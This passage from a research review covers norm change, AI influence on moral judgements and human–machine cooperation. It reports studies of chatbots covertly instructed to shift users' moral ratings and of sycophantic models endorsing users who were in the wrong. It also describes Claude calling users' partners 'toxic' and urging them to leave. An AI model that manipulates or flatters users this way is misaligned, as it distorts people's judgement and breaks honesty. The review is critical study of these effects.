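In many runs, conformity came first and punishment later replaced it. Groups that happened to be cooperative stayed that way for a while because their members copied one another. In one typical run, cooperation then dropped to about 50% for roughly a thousand generations, until groups with many punishers appeared and spread. Conformity faded once punishment was sustaining cooperation. Societies that relied on punishment cooperated more, and more reliably, than those that relied on conformity.

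Kido and Takezawa built competition between groups into their simulation, so it shows what such competition could lead to, not that it took place. They also kept the moral code fixed, so nobody in the model can change it. They had each new generation pick its first behaviour at random. When children copied their parents instead, conformity was so strong that cooperation could not emerge once free-riding was established.

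### Tipping points

Conformity usually protects an established norm, but it can also make the norm collapse quickly. Return to the villagers who watch three people and do what most of them do, and suppose that everyone shakes hands. A few villagers then decide to bow, and nothing will change their minds. If they make up less than a ninth of the village, the new greeting stalls. If they make up more, it eventually takes over:

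| Villagers committed to bowing | Share who bow after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 12% | 26% | 36% | 98% |

A two-point difference in the size of the minority decides the outcome. The change is easy to miss at first because most of it happens in the last ten rounds. Once everybody bows, the new greeting will survive even if the committed villagers leave, because newcomers will see no other greeting.

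Many people may privately want a change and still wait for others to begin. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that moving first often puts people at a disadvantage, even when they share reasons to change. The handshake became inappropriate almost overnight when COVID-19 arrived, though the virus, not a committed minority, triggered that change.

In a 2018 online experiment, the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a minority could change a group's shared choice. Participants met in changing pairs, tried to agree on a name for a face in a picture, and earned money when their answers matched. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced a minority who always insisted on a different one. The group switched to the new name only when that minority was large enough.

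This is good evidence that tipping points can occur among real people, but weaker evidence about how large a minority has to be to cause one elsewhere. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites studies that suggest a threshold between 10% and 40%, but also evidence that some changes in English and Spanish usage needed a minority of only 0.3%. In the village, the figure of one ninth depends entirely on the assumption that people watch three others.

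The participants also had little reason to prefer one name to another. Someone who thinks divorce is a sin will not drop that view to match a stranger's answer, and may be as committed as any reformer. If 5% of the villagers refuse ever to give up the handshake and 12% are committed to bowing, bowing stalls at about 25%. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks in the Presence of Competing Committed Groups* reports a similar result from a more detailed model. When the committed opposition is large enough, there is no tipping point, and each extra reformer increases support only slightly.

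Which people the reformers win over can also matter. Andrighetto and colleagues describe models by Charles Efferson and colleagues of campaigns against harmful norms. In these models, starting with the people most willing to change is likely to do the least for people's welfare, even though it is the obvious plan.

Finally, people who switch to a new name for a face have changed a convention, not a value. Something similar may be true of many norms that reach a tipping point. A man who stops telling sexist jokes because his colleagues no longer laugh may hold the same views as before. But his children, who never hear the jokes, may grow up with different values.

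## Can conversations with AI change a person's values?

A few minutes with a chatbot can change how wrong people think a particular act is, but experiments so far haven't shown that it changes their values. Values are general and lasting, so a person whose values had changed should judge a wide range of cases differently, and still do so months later.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, based on an experiment in Hong Kong with 53 people whose average age was 23. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, or a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and rated on a similar scale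 how much punishment the person deserved.

After rating each scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and had hidden instructions to shift the participant's rating. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated all eight a third time after 14 to 16 days.

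The direction of persuasion depended on the first rating. If it was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, for strictness. At exactly 5, it chose at random. Its instructions were to appear neutral and work through questions and comparisons. To make someone more lenient, it could mention the pressure the wrongdoer was under, or point out that the harm could be undone. To make someone stricter, it could mention harm that the wrongdoer should have foreseen. These were the average ratings:

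| | Before the chat | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both sets of ratings that the chatbot tried to change moved in the intended direction, and neither had moved back two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody noticed the persuasion, though participants might have noticed it and not minded.

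They also cite earlier research in which people who adjusted their opinions to match other people's went back to their old ones within about three days. They suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by humans. But their experiment had no human persuader, so it can't show which lasts longer.

### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. This is called regression to the mean.

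For example, suppose a man usually thinks the manager's behaviour deserves a 6, but his mood affects his answer, so on any given day he is equally likely to say 4, 6 or 8. If he says 8 today, the chatbot will argue for leniency, and his answer in two weeks will be 6 on average, two points lower. If he says 4 today, the chatbot will argue for strictness, and his later answer will be two points higher on average. In both cases, the chatbot will seem to have persuaded him, even if he ignored everything it said.

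The control ratings in the table can't rule this out, because they combine high and low ratings. Their average started near the middle of the scale, and any rise among the low ratings would have offset a fall among the high ones.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean in their supplement. They split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it, and compared each group with persuaded ratings that began on the same side. Only the persuaded ratings changed significantly between the first and second ratings. The difference from the controls was clear for strictness (*p* = 0.008) but only just significant for leniency (*p* = 0.045, where 0.05 is the usual cut-off). So regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. People can also remember and repeat an answer they gave five minutes ago, which makes much regression unlikely.

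Two weeks later, they are less likely to remember it. Between the second and third ratings, the control group's ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (*p* = 0.005), although no one had argued for leniency. The persuaded participants' ratings stayed about the same, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted.

But the control group's ratings may have moved toward the persuaded group's. Suppose two groups both start at 7.5, and the chatbot lowers one of them to 7.0. Two weeks later that group is still at 7.0, but the other has drifted down to 7.1 on its own, so the chatbot's remaining effect is only 0.1. Measuring that effect requires comparing the two groups' changes from the first rating to the third. The supplement compares the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third.

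The evidence that the effect grew over the two weeks is even weaker. The persuaded ratings did not change significantly between the second rating and the third, and regression to the mean could explain the small change.

The experiment has another weakness, which the supplement doesn't address. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and only the persuasive conversations were about the scenario. People who spend five minutes thinking about a scenario may see more sides to it and rate it more moderately, whatever the chatbot's aim. A fairer test would choose the direction at random, so that some people who answered 8 would hear arguments for a 9. It would also have the neutral chatbot discuss the scenario without taking a side.

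### A change of judgement or a change of values?

Even if the whole effect were real and lasting, it would be a change in how people judged the scenarios they had discussed, which can happen without a change in values if they learn or imagine new facts. A participant who came to judge the manager less harshly might still think favouritism is as bad as ever, but now suspect that the owner had pressed the manager to promote her. The chatbot's instructions encouraged this kind of change by telling it to bring up motives and missing information.

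The results also give some reason to doubt that people's general outlook changed. The 26 people in the first row of the table heard arguments for strictness about some scenarios and for leniency about others. Someone who becomes harsher about the teacher and gentler about the manager hasn't become stricter overall. She might have changed two narrower values, one about hurting children and one about favouring relatives. Researchers could test this by asking about cases she hadn't discussed, such as a football coach who always picks his own son.

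Punishment ratings changed less consistently. Right after the conversations, they had shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction compared with the controls, but two weeks later the difference was not significant. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the ratings did not fall significantly at any point. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 4.25 after two weeks, but this result comes from only 26 people.

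If people had come to care more about a kind of wrong, we might expect them to want harsher punishment for it. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and that people judge punishment partly separately from immorality. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also suggests that the effect did not spread far beyond what the chatbot argued about.

### Flattery in ordinary advice

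In ordinary use, chatbots are more likely to influence people's morals through sycophancy than through secret instructions to do so, which few users encounter. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users more than the facts warrant.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

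Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, described in their 2025 preprint. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", in the preprint's words, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and wrong. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

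On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined being in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

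Participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but the advice influenced their judgement just as much. They also rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to come back for advice after receiving them, which gives companies a reason to keep their products approving.

The study's main limitation is that it compares an approving chatbot only with a critical one. If the critical chatbot makes people contrite, the approving one will look harmful even if it has no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

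Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, in an extra experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than people who talked to the neutral one. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But criticism may well explain part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

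As in Hong Kong, these are judgements of particular cases. A man can become surer that he was right in one quarrel and still believe as firmly as ever that people should apologise when they are wrong. If a chatbot told him he was right after every quarrel for ten years, he might lose the habit of apologising and eventually stop thinking it important. That is plausible, but an experiment with a single conversation can't test it.

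### Writing with a biased assistant

AI can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text arguing for one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

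A larger study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), tried this with more serious topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that its suggestions were biased.

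Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not stop the AI's suggestions from changing their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers suggest this is because people who accept the suggestions are in effect writing the biased view themselves, which earlier psychology research shows can change what a person thinks.

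An opinion about the death penalty is closer to a value than a rating of one manager's conduct is, because it covers many cases and often rests on deep convictions about justice or mercy. But the opinion can change even when those convictions don't. Someone who has always thought it terrible to convict innocent people may turn against the death penalty after reading that courts sometimes do so. The participants also answered the survey soon after writing, so their new opinions may not have lasted.

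These experiments fall between deliberate persuasion and ordinary use, because the researchers biased the assistant on purpose but the participants were just trying to write something. A commercial assistant could be biased because its makers wanted it to be, or because of a pattern in its training data that nobody chose. The experiments show that a biased assistant can change opinions, but they don't show how biased commercial assistants are. If millions of people used the same biased assistant, their opinions could also become more alike.

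### What people ask Claude

The largest source of evidence about ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The conversations came from a single week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people read and rated them.

Sharma and colleagues define values as Schwartz does. They looked for conversations in which users handed their moral judgements over to the AI, because the AI's values could then override the users' own. They rated this risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, a user might say he trusts only the AI's ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases.

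Many of the worrying conversations were about relationships. In some, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said the user must leave. The users had nearly always asked for a verdict and rarely objected to it.

A person can let an AI make a judgement for them without changing their values. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative may want help applying standards she already has. If Claude gives a bad answer, she may leave a good relationship even though her values haven't changed.

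Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the influence had actually distorted something:

- **Beliefs:** in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,000, users seemed to have accepted a false picture of reality, such as a conspiracy theory.
- **Actions:** in 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".
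- **Value judgements:** they found no cases.

The last result is less reassuring than it sounds because the method can detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone who had really adopted new values would probably not regret the change. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can also lose touch with their values in a human relationship and realise it only years later.

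The company was also studying its own product and using its own models as judges. The main model's rating was within one step of the human rating over 95% of the time. That is an easy test to pass on a four-step scale, because a rating of "none" counts as matching a rating of "mild".

Among conversations on which users had left feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk of some kind seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because of changes in Claude, in who left feedback, or in how much they trusted AI. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such feedback to train their models, so they could unintentionally encourage the behaviour.

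### Does any study follow people for months?

None of these studies follows the same people for even one month:

| Study | Contact with AI | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | four persuasive talks of five minutes each | about two weeks later |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | one talk of eight rounds | straight after |
| Jakesch and colleagues | one writing task | straight after |
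| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | writing with suggestions | straight after |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, main study | 12 talks over three weeks | end of the three weeks |
| Sharma and colleagues | separate conversations | no follow-up |

Sharma and colleagues examined about a year of feedback, but they could study only single conversations. They could tell that one kind of conversation became more common, but not whether anyone who had many of them changed.

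The longest experiment is the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it 12 times about personal matters where they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined than the neutral group to take their problems to the AI. By the end, they were nearly as likely to want its advice as that of close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70), but they spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. The two groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong.

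None of these is a direct measure of values, though intellectual humility comes fairly close. If friends began to seem like hard work compared with a chatbot, people might eventually value friendship less. Three weeks is too short to tell, and Ibrahim and colleagues say the effects could grow or level off over months or years.

A better study would randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow them for at least a year. It would ask about general values as well as particular cases, including cases that never came up in their conversations. It would survey people at least three times so that researchers could separate lasting changes from temporary ones, as Kiley and Vaisey did with their American panel.

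Such a study would have to be large. Kiley and Vaisey found that, on most questions, less than 1% of adults made a lasting change over two years. Suppose a chatbot raised the rate from 1% to 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if they could identify every lasting change without error. In practice they would need more, because survey answers often vary for no lasting reason. They might do better to start with people under 30, whose views on some questions are less settled.

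## Does dealing with machines make people more or less cooperative?

People usually cooperate less with a partner they think is a machine than with one they think is human. In two large American experiments, people who had just played with a bot also cooperated less with the next human they met. Some machines have made people more cooperative, depending on how the machines behaved and whether they could talk.

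### Do people treat machines worse than humans?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy et al., 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with either another human or an AI. Participants trusted the AI to cooperate but cooperated less with it than with a human, so fear of being cheated doesn't explain their behaviour. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) cites research finding that people feel less guilt about exploiting machines than about exploiting other people.

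Researchers call this reluctance the "machine penalty", and the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurring finding. But in two classic games, Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial partners than with people, while Japanese players treated both alike. The penalty may therefore be partly cultural, in which case it could change as people get used to machines.

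Someone might also cooperate less with a machine because it plays differently from a human. To control for this, Harrell and Traeger had 4,171 Americans play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a computer program, but told some of them that it was a human. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

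In the first of their two experiments, believing that the partner was a bot rather than a human cut the odds of cooperating by 65%. The odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so someone with a 60% chance of cooperating with a human would have about a 34% chance of cooperating with an identical bot.

Participants increasingly took advantage of bots that always cooperated, compared with supposed humans who did the same. But by the seventh round, they cooperated more with bots that always defected than with supposed humans who did the same. Harrell and Traeger suggest that participants may have been trying to coax the bots into cooperating, or that people put up with behaviour from a bot that they would resent in a person.

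### Does talking to the machine help?

Unlike these bots, modern chatbots can speak. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each participant played seven games. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average.

| Partner | When they could chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
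|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | never | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 85% |
| Another participant | before every round | about 77% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a human. The 8-point difference in the AI's favour was only marginally significant, and was no longer statistically detectable in the last three games.

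This experiment can't show whether conversation removes the machine penalty. Nobody played with a human without chatting, so there may have been no penalty to remove.

High cooperation in a repeated game also doesn't require goodwill. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 37 and their partner nothing. Suppose the partner stops cooperating for good after one betrayal. Over an average game of five rounds, a player earns 150 points by always cooperating (5 × 30) and 105 by always defecting (37 + 4 × 17). Even someone who cares only about points should therefore cooperate if they expect such a partner, and a conversation can help them to expect one.

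GPT-5.2 was hard to exploit. It started by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, but after a betrayal it retaliated for longer than humans did. When cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first.

People also seem to have used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40% played tit for tat with a human, but none did with the AI. Only 15% cooperated with a human whatever happened, compared with 40% with the AI. These estimates are uncertain because hardly anyone defected, so there were few chances to see who would retaliate.

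An earlier experiment with 1,152 people also suggests that people don't cooperate with an AI just because it is nice. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), participants played a game with AI agents that had a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as people give one another, even though they sometimes broke promises they had made before the game. The cooperative agents may have seemed easy to exploit.

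The penalty may also be weaker in groups. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put one bot with three people in a repeated public goods game and concluded that behaviour, rather than identity, drives cooperation in such groups. A person who refuses to contribute because one member is a bot also costs two other humans money, which may discourage them from doing so.

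### Letting a machine decide

People can have machines act for them, as well as dealing with them as partners. A manager who wants to mislead a customer normally needs a willing employee, and some employees will refuse, but a software agent may just carry out the instruction. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, research by Nils Köbis and colleagues suggests that delegation can make dishonesty easier when a machine follows instructions that a human might reject.

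The manager's values may not have changed, since she may have been willing to mislead customers all along and only lacked a helper. Still, a society enforces its norms partly through employees who refuse to break them, and a company that replaces those employees with software loses that check.

Delegation also affects how other people respond. In an online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) told players that ChatGPT had taken over their partner's decision. The players became less fair, less trusting, less trustworthy and less cooperative, even though their choices still affected other people. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) point out in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* that this happened only when players knew about ChatGPT's role, not when they were unsure whether they faced a human or an AI.

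Yet delegating every decision to machines can help a group cooperate. In a collective-risk dilemma, a group must collect enough contributions to avoid a probable disaster. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which groups avoided the disaster more often when artificial delegates made all the decisions. Groups of three humans and three machines did no better than all-human groups, but the humans in them earned more, which suggests that they left some of the contributing to the machines.

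### Three ways to program the machines

If people exploit generous machines, a government that wants more cooperation might need to program them differently. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, compared three policies in a computer simulation, which the journal *npj Complexity* published in 2026. The simulated people play the public goods game in groups of five, and machines replace some of the other players in each group:

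- **Machines always contribute**, because the law requires it.
- **People control the machines** around them and can make them contribute or not.
- **Machines copy people**, so that they contribute if the person they are playing with does.

Consider a player, Ben, who has 1 unit and plays with two machines and two other people. The multiplier is 3, and the other two people keep their money. If Ben controls the machines, he will tell them to contribute, since this costs him nothing and makes the pot bigger. He ends up with the following:

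| Policy | Ben contributes | Ben keeps his unit |
|---|---|---|
| Machines always contribute | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Ben controls the machines | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Machines copy Ben | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Under the first two policies, Ben earns 0.4 more by keeping his unit. The machines' contributions make him richer, but they give him no reason to contribute because the machines contribute regardless of what he does. His choice determines how full the pot is only with the copying machines.

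Without machines, Ben gains by contributing only if the multiplier *r* is more than 5, the number of players. If two machines copy him, contributing puts three units in the pot instead of none. He gives up one unit and gets back 3*r*/5, which is more than 1 whenever *r* exceeds 5/3, or about 1.67. If only one machine copied him, *r* would have to exceed 2.5. If all four of the other players copied him, any multiplier above 1 would be enough, so there would be no dilemma.

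Hintze and Adami derive the same result for any group. If a player has *k* others in the group and a share *ρ* of them copy the player's choice, contributing pays when:

*r* > (*k* + 1) / (*ρk* + 1)

With *k* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 5/3. (One line of the derivation in their 2024 preprint leaves out an *r*, but the final formula is correct.) The threshold doesn't depend on what the rest of the group does, because their contributions raise Ben's earnings by the same amount whether he contributes or not.

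Their simulation agrees with the formula. It follows 1,024 players for 10,000 generations, each with some probability of contributing, and players who earn more are more likely to pass theirs on. Machines that always contributed didn't change the players' behaviour. When players controlled the machines, the machines evolved to contribute while the players kept their money. *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, in The Brighter Side of News, says this policy "backfired", but the players were no less cooperative than they would have been without machines. Only machines that copied the players lowered the multiplier at which players began to cooperate.

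### Who pays for the copying machines?

In the simulation, nobody loses anything when the machines contribute. The preprint's example is a driver who programs self-driving cars to let her in from a slip road. The other cars have to wait, but she loses nothing when they do.

The result depends on this assumption. If Ben had to supply the units that his two copying machines put in, he would give up 3 units and get back 3*r*/5. He would then gain from contributing only if *r* were above 5, the same as without machines. The copying machines work like a donor who promises to match every gift to charity. Such a promise can make people more generous, but someone has to provide the matching money.

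The simulated people also care only about what they earn. Real people sometimes respond to generosity even when they could exploit it. Harrell and Traeger's participants were more likely to cooperate with partners who always cooperated than with partners who chose at random, although neither kind would have punished them for defecting. A law that made machines generous might therefore affect real people in ways this simulation can't show. According to The Brighter Side of News, the published version of the simulation study contains a warning against applying its results directly to the real world.

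Other models give different results because their assumptions differ. In one model of the prisoner's dilemma, AI that helps everyone, even defectors, can promote more cooperation among humans than AI that chooses whom to help.

In Terrucha and colleagues' model of the collective-risk dilemma, people cooperate less when machines are generous. For example, a group might have three people and three machines, with each person holding 10 units and able to contribute 2. If fewer than three members contribute, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. When all three machines contribute, the group is safe without any help from the people, so a person who contributes ends up with 8 units instead of 10. When no machine contributes, all three people must. If the other two do, a person who contributes keeps 8 units, while one who refuses has only a 10% chance of keeping 10.

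A selfish person therefore contributes when the machines contribute little and stops when they contribute a lot. In the model, cooperation among humans falls sharply when the risk is high and the machines are cooperative. When the risk is low, adding machines makes groups more successful without making the humans less cooperative. People who stop contributing because the machines have done enough are not necessarily harming anyone, but the group then depends on the machines.

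### Does the effect spill over to other people?

After the rounds with the program, Harrell and Traeger's participants played ten more with a real person they hadn't met before. In the first experiment, those who thought their earlier partner was a bot had 0.48 times the odds of cooperating with the new person. Compared with the odds after a partner who chose randomly, the odds of cooperating were 3.11 times as high after one who played tit for tat and 1.86 times as high after one who always cooperated.

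To see how these effects combine, suppose a person has a 40% chance of cooperating after playing with a "human" who chose at random. The 40% is invented, but the other figures follow from the measured odds, leaving aside changes from round to round:

| Earlier partner's behaviour | Participant thought it was human | Participant thought it was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 24% |
| Always cooperated | 55% | 37% |
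| Tit for tat | 67% | 50% |

A tit-for-tat bot leaves people more cooperative than a random human does, but less cooperative than a tit-for-tat human does. A well-designed machine could therefore encourage cooperation, but less than the person it replaced did.

The experiment does not show that bots make people less cooperative, because everyone had an earlier partner of some kind. Playing with a "human" may have made people more cooperative, while playing with a bot had no effect. Even then, cooperation could fall if machines replaced exchanges that people used to have with one another, but it would not fall if exchanges with machines were added to those.

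The first experiment may also exaggerate the effect. It paired people whose earlier partners were of the same kind, so two people who had just played with a bot could make each other less cooperative. Harrell and Traeger mixed the pairs in their second experiment as a stricter test, and report spillover for the two experiments combined.

Dealing with machines can also affect how people enforce norms. Harrell and Traeger describe earlier experiments in which people became less willing to punish an unfair human after dealing with an unfair algorithm. That could weaken cooperation, which often depends on people who are willing to punish free-riders. But *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024) reports the effect in its title from two studies, so people don't simply become more tolerant of bad behaviour.

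### How automatic steering stopped drivers taking turns

A machine can change how two people treat each other even when neither is playing against it. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), pairs of people steered small robot cars towards each other over the internet. Each driver could go straight or swerve. Swerving took longer, but if both went straight, neither got through.

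With invented numbers that fit the game, a driver's earnings on each trip are:

| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | 10 |
| Swerve | 6 | 6 |

The best arrangement that treats both drivers equally is taking turns swerving, which gives each an average of 8. If both swerve every time, each gets only 6. But taking turns requires one driver to swerve now and trust the other to swerve next time.

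Drivers whose cars braked automatically gave way to each other more often, but drivers whose cars steered automatically never developed the habit of taking turns. Drivers with automatic steering also hardly sent any messages when they could, although messages helped other pairs cooperate. The researchers think that automatic braking supported the drivers' own decisions, while automatic steering replaced them. Drivers have little reason to work out whose turn it is if their car will get out of the way by itself.

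The effect of automatic steering was still visible after the researchers switched it off, according to a summary by Sony CSL, a research laboratory. This is the most interesting result for anyone worried about lasting habits, but the sample was small. *Chicken game with safety assistance* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), the data set, covers 150 pairs in ten conditions, so only 15 pairs switched from automatic steering to manual driving. The researchers also tested them within an experiment, not after years of driving.

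*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) later compared robot cars in a real space with virtual cars. The 120 pairs of drivers talked more and took better care of each other's interests when the cars were real. Automatic steering again made drivers focus on themselves, and this outweighed the benefit of realism. But automatic steering also improved their performance, so people may give up reciprocity without noticing any loss.

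### Suspicion without contact

Atella-Suri and Kube found that people can become less cooperative merely because others might be using AI. They had participants play a public goods game once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Participants in the main comparison were not allowed to use AI. Some knew that nobody else in their group was either, while others were told that the ban didn't apply to everyone.

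Participants who thought that others might be using AI contributed an average of 7.39 tokens, 22% less than the 9.53 contributed in the group without AI. (The paper's figure of 29% is the difference as a share of the lower number.) These participants also felt more distant from the other members of their group.

The possibility of AI hardly changed how many people planned to match others' contributions, but it lowered their estimates of how much other people think one should contribute. As far as a single game can show, it weakened the perceived norm more than people's underlying readiness to cooperate.

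Atella-Suri and Kube describe a related experiment by Shen and colleagues in which some players had a chatbot to advise them and their partners did not. The partners saw the assisted players as colder and more competitive, but overall cooperation did not change significantly.

### Machines that bring people together

Some bots have helped groups of people work together better. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a 2017 experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which people had to coordinate their choices across a network. A few bots at the centre of the network helped them succeed if the bots sometimes acted at random, probably because this got the group out of bad arrangements. Everyone in that game wanted the same outcome, so the result shows better coordination rather than greater willingness to make sacrifices. But in public goods experiments on networks, a single bot has raised cooperation by changing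 who was connected to whom.

The wider evidence is mixed. Terrucha and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies that tried to make people more helpful or cooperative with robots and virtual agents. Just over half reported positive effects, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. In a rating game modelled on online marketplaces, people did better when bots cooperated more, but also used deceptive strategies more often.

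If people can choose their partners, reliable machines may replace human ones. Jiang (2025) reports three experiments with 975 people, in which bots behaved more generously than humans. When people didn't know which partners were bots, they didn't prefer the bots, and they gave humans credit for some of the bots' behaviour. When the bots were labelled, people avoided them at first but gradually learned that they were better partners, and the bots began to outcompete the humans. That competition could push people to become more generous so that others choose them, or it could lead people to stop dealing with one another.

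### Which results hold for newer AI?

Much of this research used programs far simpler than today's chatbots:

| Study | What took the machine's part |
|---|---|
| Harrell and Traeger | scripts that followed one of four rules |
| Shirado and colleagues | automatic braking and steering |
| Hintze and Adami | simulated machines playing with simulated people |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT |
| Anwar and Georgalos | GPT-5.2 |
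| Atella-Suri and Kube | nothing, only the knowledge that others might use AI |

The machine penalty has appeared again with language models. Dvorak and colleagues found it when ChatGPT made the partner's decision. Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of it with a newer model, but only in games where people could talk and would meet the same partner again. Conversation seems to raise cooperation with language models, which fits older research on machines that could send simple prepared messages.

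The evidence on spillover is less up to date. The driving result held up in a second experiment, but largely the same team ran it, with the same kind of steering aid. Harrell and Traeger's bots could not talk, explain themselves or apologise. Researchers could repeat their experiment by having people talk and play with a chatbot before pairing them with a stranger.

It is hard to predict how people who have just cooperated with a chatbot will treat a stranger. They might carry their good mood over to the stranger. But they might also have got used to a partner that almost never cheats first, and so react badly when the stranger does. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) ask whether people will begin to expect humans in some relationships to behave more like AI. They propose surveys of what people expect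 from a human and an AI in the same role, such as a teacher or a friend. Repeating such surveys over many years could show whether people's demands on one another were rising.

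## Could AI change values by changing how people live?

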